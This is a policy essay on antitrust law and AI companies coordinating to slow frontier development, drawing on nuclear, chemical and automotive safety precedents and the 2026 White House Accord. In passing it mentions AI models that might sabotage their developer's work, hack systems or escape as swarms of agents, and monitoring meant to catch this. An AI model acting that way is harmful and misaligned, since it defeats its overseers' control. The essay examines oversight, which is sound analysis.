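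Stanley Woodward, who oversees the division now, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could accommodate safety work, pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a model, and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". He was reportedly also considering new guidance. President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to run the division in July, so its position may change when Woodward is no longer in charge.

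Despite their differences in tone, these officials all accept cooperation on threats and testing, and none of them endorsed an agreement on speed. The companies appear to want more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Most of the antitrust experts on a panel asked about this in November opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One of them cited the engineers' case and warned that if safety could excuse a limit on competition, other social goals would be used the same way.

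On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, without waiting for the agencies to act. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies used the essay and their executives' public replies to it to agree to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

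The subscribers' main difficulty will be proving that the companies made an agreement. The executives endorsed the same plan within a day, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators, but none of Amodei's rivals promised a slower pace. The companies can argue that each was only giving an opinion.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration, and the subscribers opposed both (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused the separation, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That procedural ruling did not settle whether the companies had agreed to anything. Even a weak case may discourage cooperation, though, because it shows that a public exchange about safety can bring a lawsuit within a week, regardless of what Woodward says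 in a meeting.

### Safety agreement or cartel

Sacks sees the request for an exemption as a way for the leading companies to capture their regulator. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, although they want safety talks. The objection is strong because an agreement to slow down can be profitable even when it prevents no danger.

Suppose the two companies that share a market worth 100 face no risk of disaster from speed, but going fast costs each of them 10 in extra computing. If both race, each gets 50 and pays 10, leaving 40. If both agree to go slowly, each keeps 50. They gain 10 each, their customers wait longer for better products, and nobody is safer. In the original example, where a race risks a disaster, each company gains 5 from the same agreement. An outsider who looked only at profits could not tell the safety agreement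 from the cartel, and would need technical evidence about the danger.

Felstead accepts that suspicion of agreements among competitors is well founded. He wants a narrow mechanism for AI companies, with conditions that stop it from covering ordinary collusion, rather than a general exemption. S. 5105 attempts this by making companies name a specific risk in advance, but it does not require a government expert to check whether the risk is real. An end date and a published summary of each agreement would make the mechanism harder to misuse.

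David Lawrence, another antitrust lawyer, replies that limits of this kind can be ancillary to lawful cooperation. Under this long-standing doctrine, a restriction that would be illegal alone can be lawful if it is a subordinate part of a legitimate joint project that reasonably needs it. For example, two companies testing each other's unreleased models might promise not to release them until the tests are finished. The promise would limit output for a few weeks, but the testing would be much less useful without it.

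The argument works well for short delays tied to a real project. It is weaker for a two-year cap on computing power, since companies can do safety research together without one. They might answer that the research needs time to catch up, but this comes close to the engineers' 1978 claim that competition itself is the danger. Companies might also set up a token research project to justify the limit they really wanted.

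### European law

European Union law leaves slightly more room for safety arguments, but not for secret or open-ended pacts. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and names limits on "technical development" as an example. An agreement can be exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves real competition in the market. The companies must prove all four. They would find the last condition hard to meet if every frontier developer joined a pause.

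The EU also exempts joint research by competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%, as long as they do not agree to limit output. The frontier leaders are probably too large for this as well. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation might be more useful to them. For environmental agreements, the guidelines allow companies to count benefits to society at large if their customers share in them. Avoiding an AI catastrophe would benefit every customer, so the same reasoning could apply, though AI companies have not yet tested it.

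European customers can sue for their losses but cannot claim triple damages. But the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and has fined carmakers for agreeing to hold back cleaner technology. An American exemption would not bind the Commission, so companies that jointly delayed a model in Europe would also need to satisfy European law.

### What permission leaves unchanged

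Suppose Congress passed S. 5105, making it legal for the two companies in the earlier example to promise each other to be careful. At a 5% risk, their payoffs would not change, so each would still expect 76 instead of 50 by breaking the promise while the other kept it.

Permission to agree can be enough when companies would slow down if they knew the others would too, as in the 40% case with independent risks or in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region of danger. Two such companies gain a great deal from talking, and more from inspecting each other. At a 5% risk, talking alone does not help.

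Courts do not enforce illegal agreements, but if an exemption made a safety agreement lawful, they might enforce a contract that requires a company that breaks its promise to compensate the other. In the earlier example of sharing the prize, at a 5% risk, deterring a company from speeding up alone would take a payment of at least 27.4 of the 30 it gained. A contract that made it repay the full 30 would therefore give both companies reason to stay careful.

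The compensation has this effect only if it is quick and certain. Somebody must detect the breach, which probably requires embedded evaluators, and a court must award the money before the race is over. Commercial lawsuits can take years, while the race in Gan's model lasts 18 months. Companies could deposit the money with a third party in advance and let an arbitrator decide. But S. 5105 does not require this, and a developer that never signed would owe nothing.

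## How earlier industries cooperated on safety with the law's consent

Courts are probably too slow to hold AI companies to a promise during a race. But the companies that run America's nuclear plants have enforced safety standards on one another since 1979 without going to court. Other industries have also cooperated on safety, sometimes under special laws, and some of their agreements left the public worse off.

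### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after equipment failed and its operators misread what was happening. Little radiation escaped, but the accident hurt every company in the business. Utilities cancelled about 100 planned plants, and the regulator issued no new license for 32 years, according to Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*. Slowing demand for electricity also caused many of those cancellations, but utilities concluded from the accident that one operator's mistake could ruin them all. Within six months they had agreed to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

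Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Members help write its standards, but INPO has the final say. Its inspectors, who include engineers on loan from other utilities, visit each plant regularly and grade it from 1 (the best) to 4. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called this process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (quoted in Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

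INPO works under ordinary antitrust law and has needed little protection from it. In 1979 most utilities were monopolies in their own territories and sold power at prices set by state regulators, so a utility lost no customers by showing a neighbor how to run a reactor better. INPO also keeps its reports confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them from a public-interest group that had requested them.

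INPO cannot fine anyone, so it puts pressure on plants through their companies' executives and directors. Chief executives and other senior managers of the member companies sit on its board, and it briefs each chief executive on the results. If a plant's managers ignore a warning, INPO goes to the company's directors, which can lead to a shutdown or the replacement of executives. Grades also affect a plant's insurance premium and coverage. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) points out that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by utilities, requires its members to belong to INPO. A utility that left INPO would therefore have to find other insurance.

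According to Wallace, some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more power. Even then it sometimes needed the regulator's help. It had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's leadership, blaming the company's management, and within about a year the chairman and the president had both left.

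Safety improved a great deal. In the 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it would have produced at full power all year, and it shut down automatically seven times a year. Wallace, a former vice chairman of Constellation Energy, which owned nuclear plants, reports that by 2011 the figures were 91% and zero, and that radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. He credits INPO and self-regulation.

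It is hard to say how much credit INPO deserves. The NRC tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained experience. Many states later opened their electricity markets to competition, which made an idle reactor more expensive for its owner. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that deregulation and the sale of plants to fewer, larger owners raised operating performance by about 10%. A 1998 MIT study described by Camacho modeled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. But every plant had joined, so no one could compare members with non-members. INPO's head of industry strategy says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the utilities' teams "deserve the bulk of the credit".

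INPO and the NRC did not catch years of corrosion that led to a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

The work INPO pushed its members to do also made them money. Place puts the cost of recovering from one simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million, so a plant that still had seven a year would lose about $70 million annually. An AI company that tests a model for three more months, by contrast, usually gives up money.

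Of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new kinds of reactor, only one had joined INPO's program for suppliers when Camacho wrote in April. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. Many of the new companies come from Silicon Valley and have never run a plant, so they have not seen INPO's benefits, but an accident at one of their reactors would still damage the established operators. Nieh has defended plans for fewer NRC inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. In 1991 GAO, the audit office of Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. If the NRC now inspects less because INPO works, INPO may become less effective, since its success depends partly on the NRC's oversight.

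Nuclear operators also cooperated across the Cold War divide. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, companies and state agencies from both sides founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which held its first meeting in Moscow in 1989. Engineers from rival blocs began to inspect one another's reactors while their governments were still competing. This is an encouraging precedent for talks with China about AI accidents, but the reactor operators, unlike AI companies, were not racing to build the same product.

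### Warnings about hackers

Since the late 1990s, companies in banking, electric power and other industries have run information sharing and analysis centers, through which members warn each other about cyberattacks. A bank that describes an attack helps its rivals block it without revealing its own prices or plans. Members choose what to share and face no penalty for sharing nothing.

Lawyers still worried about competitors exchanging information. In 2000 the Justice Department told a research institute for the power industry that it did not intend to challenge such an exchange, and in April 2014 it issued a general statement with the Federal Trade Commission. According to Mondaq, the statement covers technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, and distinguishes it from information about prices, output, customers and strategy. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing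 Act of 2015, which added the antitrust exemption, also protects companies from other suits over sharing threat data. Before sharing it, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

The exemption has not ensured that companies use it. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing. The legal protection did not change during that period. Nobody has a good measure of how many attacks the sharing has prevented, since a blocked attack often leaves no record.

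The 2015 Act also shows that a temporary exemption can lapse. It expired on 1 October 2025, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports a second lapse since. Congress restored the protection retroactively, according to Brown's *Congress reauthorizes CISA 2015 through September but then what*, but a company that shared data during a gap could not be sure it would. The latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026. The House has voted to extend the law through 2035 in its annual defense bill, but the bill had stalled in the Senate when MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* was published. An AI company joining a two-year pause under a similar exemption would want to be sure the exemption would last as long as the pause.

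AI companies have copied the sharing centers through the Frontier Model Forum, which announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) says that the public knows few details of how it works. Threat sharing suits these companies because they give up little by doing it, and for the same reason it does little to slow the race. Warnings about hackers can make a model harder for outside rivals to copy, but they don't reduce a company's reasons to release its next model quickly.

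### Emergency agreements

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government sponsor agreements among competitors. The President, or an official acting for him, must find that conditions may threaten the national defense or preparations for it. The sponsoring agency then works out the terms with companies in meetings that a government official chairs. The Attorney General must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defense against federal and state antitrust suits, and the agreement ends after five years unless the government renews it.

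In an emergency, companies can also raise the agreement as a defense if carrying it out is the main reason they broke another contract. S. 5105, the Senate bill on AI coordination, has no clear equivalent. The omission could matter to an AI developer with tens of billions of dollars in computing contracts, although a court might find that a pause had not prevented the developer from paying.

Most of the Act is in force only until 11 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the expiry to that date from 30 September, and the President signed the package on 2 September. The main powers have lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Section 708 does not depend on these extensions. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production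 Act* (2025) lists it, by its code number, among the few provisions with no expiry date.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to set up an agreement that let companies coordinate the supply of medical goods. The agreement took effect in August 2020, five months after the President declared a national emergency. The first detailed plan, for masks and other protective equipment, followed in December.

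Antitrust letters were much faster. In March 2020 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer pandemic requests within seven days of receiving the information they needed, instead of the usual months. On 4 April the department told five medical distributors that it did not intend to challenge their work with the government to find and deliver protective equipment. In July it gave the same answer to six drug companies that planned to share information on factories and materials for antibody treatments and had promised not to exchange prices.

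The letters show that the agencies can act as quickly as an emergency requires when they want to. It is much less clear whether the letters got masks to hospitals sooner, because the government was also buying supplies, chartering flights and directing deliveries.

Every company in these arrangements wanted to supply more goods, which is the easiest kind of cooperation for an antitrust official to approve. The Trump administration also uses the Act to increase supply. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* describes a plan to spend $150 million under the Act to raise fuel production. Section 708 does not rule out an agreement to produce less, but the President or his delegate would have to find that AI threatens the national defense more than a slowdown would. Trump has argued instead that the country's safety depends on winning the AI race.

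### Carmakers who agreed to hold back

By 1953 officials in Los Angeles were blaming car exhaust for the city's smog, and American carmakers agreed to work on the problem together through their trade association. In 1955 they promised to share patents on pollution controls without charging each other royalties. On paper, the plan included the joint research and open access to results that many people now want from AI companies.

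The Justice Department sued in January 1969, alleging that the companies had used the arrangement to keep any of them from gaining an advantage by fitting better equipment first, and that they had agreed on dates before which nobody would install certain devices. California required exhaust controls only once it had approved at least two that worked, and the companies said theirs could not be ready before the 1967 model year. In 1964 the state approved four devices from outside manufacturers, which triggered the requirement for 1966 models. The carmakers then fitted their own devices a year earlier than they had said was possible.

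The companies had no legal protection for any of this. In October 1969, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Without admitting guilt, they agreed to stop restricting one another's work on pollution controls and to license their existing patents for free. The case never went to trial, so no court decided how much cleaner the air would have been without their earlier agreement.

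In Gan's model, companies stop hurrying if every advance reaches all of them on the same day. The carmakers' agreement worked the same way for safety equipment. Buyers had little reason to pay extra for cleaner air that everyone would breathe, so a carmaker gained little from being first with a device except the chance to embarrass a rival, and the agreement removed even that. AI companies that promised to share all their safety research could weaken one another's reasons to do that research, unless customers or regulators rewarded the company with the better safeguard.

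European carmakers made a similar agreement decades later. From 2009 to 2014 Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held technical meetings about systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. The European Commission found that they had agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills. It also found that they had assured one another that none would clean its exhaust much better than the law required, although the technology allowed it. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €727 million.

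The Commission also identified lawful parts of the same talks, including a common design for the AdBlue filler neck and shared quality standards for the liquid. Competitors could agree on these standards, but each had to remain free to clean exhaust more thoroughly than its rivals. AI companies using a common test would need the same freedom to exceed its requirements, because companies that agree on a safety floor may also agree that nobody needs to do better.

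### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry had as strong a reason to cooperate as the nuclear industry did. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in chemical companies fell. In 1988 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and dealing with neighbors. Companies had to accept the codes to remain members.

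The program needed no antitrust exemption because the codes did not limit what anyone produced or charged. It had little enforcement in its first decade. Members reported on their own progress, and the association relied on persuasion instead of expelling companies that fell behind.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, with other American chemical companies, using official data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that companies could benefit from the program's reputation without doing the work because nobody would punish them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to adjust for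 differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They found that members' plants emitted about 16% more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the program.

The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership made an accident about two thirds less likely. An explosion stops production, injures employees and makes the news, so a company gains by preventing one even if no one checks its compliance. Routine pollution costs the company much less. If the estimates are right, Responsible Care helped companies do what already served their interests but failed where the harm fell mainly on others. From 2005 the association required its members to be certified by outside auditors.

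### Which conditions AI companies meet

The nuclear power and chemical industries each had a frightening accident that damaged their reputation, and companies in both wanted to repair it. The industries differed in what happened to members that ignored the rules.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Threat sharing | Responsible Care before audits | AI companies, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Strongly | Somewhat | Strongly | Little so far |
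| Someone else inspects | Yes | No | No | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Ignoring the rules is costly | Yes | No | Rarely | No |
| A regulator can close the operation | Yes | Varies by industry | Yes, for serious breaches | No US agency licenses models |
| Cooperating costs sales | Hardly | Hardly | Some | Yes, if it delays a release |

Neither customers nor investors punished the AI industry for the break-in at Hugging Face, although shared damage may be the condition people most often assume AI companies meet. OpenAI's revenue kept growing fast, and Anthropic still completed its record share offering. A worse accident could change that, but AI companies cannot count on learning from one like Three Mile Island, which was unusual in terrifying the public without killing anyone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that companies handle rare disasters better in older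 industries that have already been through some.

Inspection would be harder to arrange than in nuclear power, where visiting engineers from other utilities learn how a reactor runs. An OpenAI engineer visiting Anthropic would learn what it plans to sell, so AI companies would need inspectors who work for none of them, such as embedded evaluators. INPO's confidentiality would also only partly suit them. Operators may admit mistakes more freely if the public will not read about them, but a company that has slowed down needs to know whether its rivals have too. An evaluator could keep the details secret and tell the other companies only whether each one had kept its promise.

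Inspection and sanctions also depend on each other. In the earlier two-company example, at a 5% risk of disaster, care becomes the better choice only if a company that speeds up alone expects a penalty of at least 27.4. If inspectors catch only half of the breaches, the penalty has to be about 54.7, which is more than the 50 that a careful company earns. INPO can threaten a utility's insurance and its executives' jobs, but an AI company that breaks a voluntary promise faces nothing comparable. Insurers, customers or cloud suppliers could penalize a developer that fails an inspection by refusing to deal with it, although rivals that organized such a refusal could face an antitrust suit for a boycott.

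In every successful case of self-policing, the government could also impose harsher measures. The Peach Bottom managers left after the NRC had closed their plant. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling, and its co-chairman said it would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). The commission also warned against putting the body inside the industry's lobbying group, but the oil companies did so anyway. President Trump's rejection of new AI rules in September removed much of the threat of regulation that might make AI companies accept a strict inspector of their own.

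None of the lawful schemes limited the pace of invention. INPO tells operators how to run existing reactors and has never asked a manufacturer to design new ones more slowly. The hacking warnings and the pandemic agreements helped companies act faster. Only the carmakers agreed to hold a technology back, and they faced two antitrust cases for it, so these industries offer no lawful precedent for a joint cap on AI training.

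## Commitments brokered by governments

In March 2016, 20 carmakers promised the US government that nearly all their new cars would have automatic emergency braking, which slows or stops a car when the driver fails to react. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, brokered the agreement together with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund. It obliged each company to do more and left it free to go further than its rivals, whereas the smog agreement that carmakers made in the 1950s had held safety equipment back.

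The carmakers would have struggled to arrange this commitment alone. The 20 companies sold more than 99% of the country's new cars and light trucks, so none of them had to fear losing buyers to a cheaper car without the brakes. They signed one text, in which each company committed to fit the brakes to at least 95% of its light vehicles by the production year starting in September 2022. The text also set a test, in which a car had to slow by at least 10 miles per hour when it approached an obstacle at 12 or 25 miles per hour, or by at least 5 at both speeds. The public could see each company's progress every year. NHTSA could have written a binding rule instead, which gave the carmakers a reason to keep their word. An official's presence also makes a government antitrust case less likely, though private plaintiffs can still sue.

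All 20 companies had met the target by the end of 2023. The Institute found that cars with automatic emergency braking run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without it. Some of this adoption would have happened anyway, because the sensors were getting cheaper and the Institute already gave its best safety ratings only to cars that had the system. NHTSA estimated that the agreement made the system standard about three years sooner than a rule would have.

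The automatic brakes that carmakers had promised only had to work at low speed. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a rule, and the version it issued in April 2024 is far stricter. From September 2029, a new car must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour, and must detect pedestrians in the dark. The carmakers' trade association sued in January 2025, saying that available technology could not meet the standard. The industry had made its earlier promise quickly, because it already knew how to build what it was promising.

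### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Governments have brokered three main sets of promises from AI companies.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 companies at first, 16 in the end | 16 at first, later 20, some of them Chinese | 6 American companies |
| Main duties | Test models before release, protect them from theft, report their limits | Publish a safety policy with risk thresholds | Controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee |
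| Who checks | Testers whom the company chooses | Nobody in particular | An auditor whom the company chooses |
| Penalties | None | None | None |
| Limit on speed | None | Stop if risks pass the company's own threshold | None |

The Biden administration obtained the 2023 promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The promises covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the companies intended to keep them until laws on the same subjects took effect. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, so the threat of regulation had weakened within 18 months of the first promises.

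In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on the 2023 commitments, using what each had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would also get zero, so the scores partly measure openness. They can also overstate how well a company behaved. OpenAI's 83% covers the period when it reportedly rushed safety tests on GPT-4o.

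The Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments arranged, went further on paper. Each company agreed to publish a policy setting thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, signed the same text as OpenAI and Google, so Seoul is the only one of the three to include any of the outside rivals that American executives worry about most.

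METR counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published policies in 2025. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored those 12 policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and none got more than 35%. The only sanction for breaking the commitments is public embarrassment. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise, and Google denied the accusation.

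### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September 2026 fits on one page. President Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed it at a lunch attended by nearly two dozen executives, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed commitments in 2023, did not sign the Accord.

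Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that problems get fixed. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both.

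The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since subscribers have already sued over the pacing debate.

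Trump told reporters that the companies are "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but nothing in the Accord's text provides for that. Each company picks its own auditor, who reports to a committee of that company's board, and Gan points out that nobody has to publish the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor and no single way of testing. OpenAI could therefore pass its audit without Anthropic learning anything about it, so the Accord does little to ease companies' doubts about their rivals.

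The companies gave up little by signing. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that they were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. The government's position changed more. Eastland reports that administration officials had distrusted the best-qualified outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favor slower AI development. With the Accord, the president endorsed outside evaluation.

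The White House has not been a convincing source of threats, though. In June it asked companies to give the government early access to new models, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final order cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30. Two weeks before the Accord, Trump dismissed the idea of any guardrail other than himself. The pressure in September came from legislators and voters. Crowell & Moring describe a wave of state laws and a bill in Congress with many of the Accord's principles, and in a Quinnipiac poll that Eastland cites, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who want stricter rules. Signing was partly a way for the president and the companies to answer those voters before the November elections.

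On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. One of its four leaders is FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who compared regulation paired with an antitrust exemption to digging a moat.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when administration officials met the six companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December, and should also announce by then how it will put its controls in place. The companies committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas they could not check most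 of the 2023 promises. It will be much harder for them to tell whether the auditor sees anything important.

### Why the Accord would not slow Gan's race

Gan applies his model to the Accord and finds that it would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on how much computing power a company puts into capability research, and a company that arrives first still wins as much as before. The three companies in his model go on putting half their computing power into that research.

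Audits could still make the race less dangerous by pushing companies to do more safety work. Gan tests this by raising every company's safety share from 5% of its computing power to 25%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, but the companies also speed up, putting 75% into capability research instead of 50%, because when safety knowledge grows faster, another month of delay prevents less harm. Under a common rule, the same safety share would cut the risk to 4.1%.

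I would not put much weight on the size of that speed-up. A company with 25% of its computing in safety and 75% in capability research has none left for customers, and no company with Anthropic's bills could do that for long. Gan's companies can, because his model leaves revenue during the race out of their payoffs. At a safety share of 10%, research rises only to about 59% and risk falls to 67.5%, which is probably nearer to what an audit could achieve. Gan says that his model cannot measure how well the audits would work. An audit that caught an escaping swarm of agents in its first hour could be very useful without changing any company's speed.

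### Pledges that bend when rivals race

A company can also promise to be careful without a government or a partner. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, the others slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that would occur if the limit bound all three. The careful company bears most of the burden by losing ground in the contest. In the two-company example at a 5% risk, a company that keeps its pledge while its rival races has an expected payoff of 19, compared with 45 if it abandons the pledge.

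Real pledges have changed as one would expect from these numbers. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not adequately safeguard the models it was building. Its 2024 policy already allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

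OpenAI's clause of April 2025 lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 policy that whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. So three of the six signatories of the Accord had already made their caution depend partly on their competitors.

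These clauses make the incentive explicit, and an exception written in advance is better than a broken promise. But one developer's careless release could give the others grounds to relax their own standards, and each would judge for itself whether the rival's safeguards were comparable, usually without seeing them. The clauses are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot keep below its threshold. Since every company sets its own threshold, it can keep that promise by raising the threshold.

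### Promising to slow if others do

The company that told Lawfare it expected to slow down if others verifiably did so was making a conditional promise. OpenAI's clause also ties a company's conduct to that of its rivals, but it has the company start out careful, whereas this promise lets a company race until others slow down. If every company promises only to slow down once others do, each can wait for the others indefinitely. A government can end the wait by naming a day on which all of them slow down together, but no government has yet tried this.

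Suppose the two companies in the example, again at a 5% risk, each promise to be careful for as long as the other is. If one breaks the promise, it takes 80 of the market until its rival finds out, and after that both race. The rival's threat to race is believable because racing is its better choice once the other company races. Keeping the promise is worth 50, while cheating is worth 76 if the rival never finds out and 45 if it finds out at once. If the market and the risk are spread evenly over the race, cheating and keeping the promise are worth the same when the rival finds out about a sixth of the way through, or three months into an 18-month race like Gan's.

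If inspectors can detect a breach faster than that, the promise is worth keeping even without a fine or a court. The limit is probably shorter in practice, since customers who have moved to the faster company may not come back. A false alarm would also be harmful, because it would start the race both companies wanted to avoid, so inspectors need to be accurate as well as quick.

They also need something definite to check, such as the capability checkpoint that Holland & Knight describe. A model that can break into software by itself at a certain rate, for example, would have to pass agreed alignment tests before its developer could train it further or release it. An evaluator could confirm that a company had stopped at the checkpoint without telling its competitors how the model works. The Accord's auditors will instead assess whether a company's safety controls are in order, but a developer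 can have excellent controls and still be training at full speed.

### The access evaluators have had

An embedded evaluator would be well placed to do this checking. Holland & Knight point out that a company can admit one without coordinating with anyone, so admitting one does not in itself raise an antitrust problem. Public accounts of evaluators working inside Anthropic or OpenAI with the employee-like access both companies promised are hard to find, and neither the Accord nor the December dates cover such access.

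Earlier arrangements gave outsiders less. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 for a few weeks before its release in August 2025, and OpenAI answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. In return, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report before it came out. That October, Anthropic let METR read an internal assessment of whether its models might sabotage the company's work, and METR published a review that disagreed with parts of it. That review is closer to what a rival would need, although METR was judging a document that Anthropic wrote.

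In each case the company decided what the evaluator could see and for how long, as OpenAI did again after the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails here, because a bank cannot ask its federal examiners to leave. A company that wanted to race in secret could narrow a voluntary evaluator's access. A contract could require the evaluator to tell the other companies within days whenever its access shrinks, even if it is not allowed to say why. The other companies could then treat the loss of access as a breach.

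## Common safety standards and compulsory testing before release

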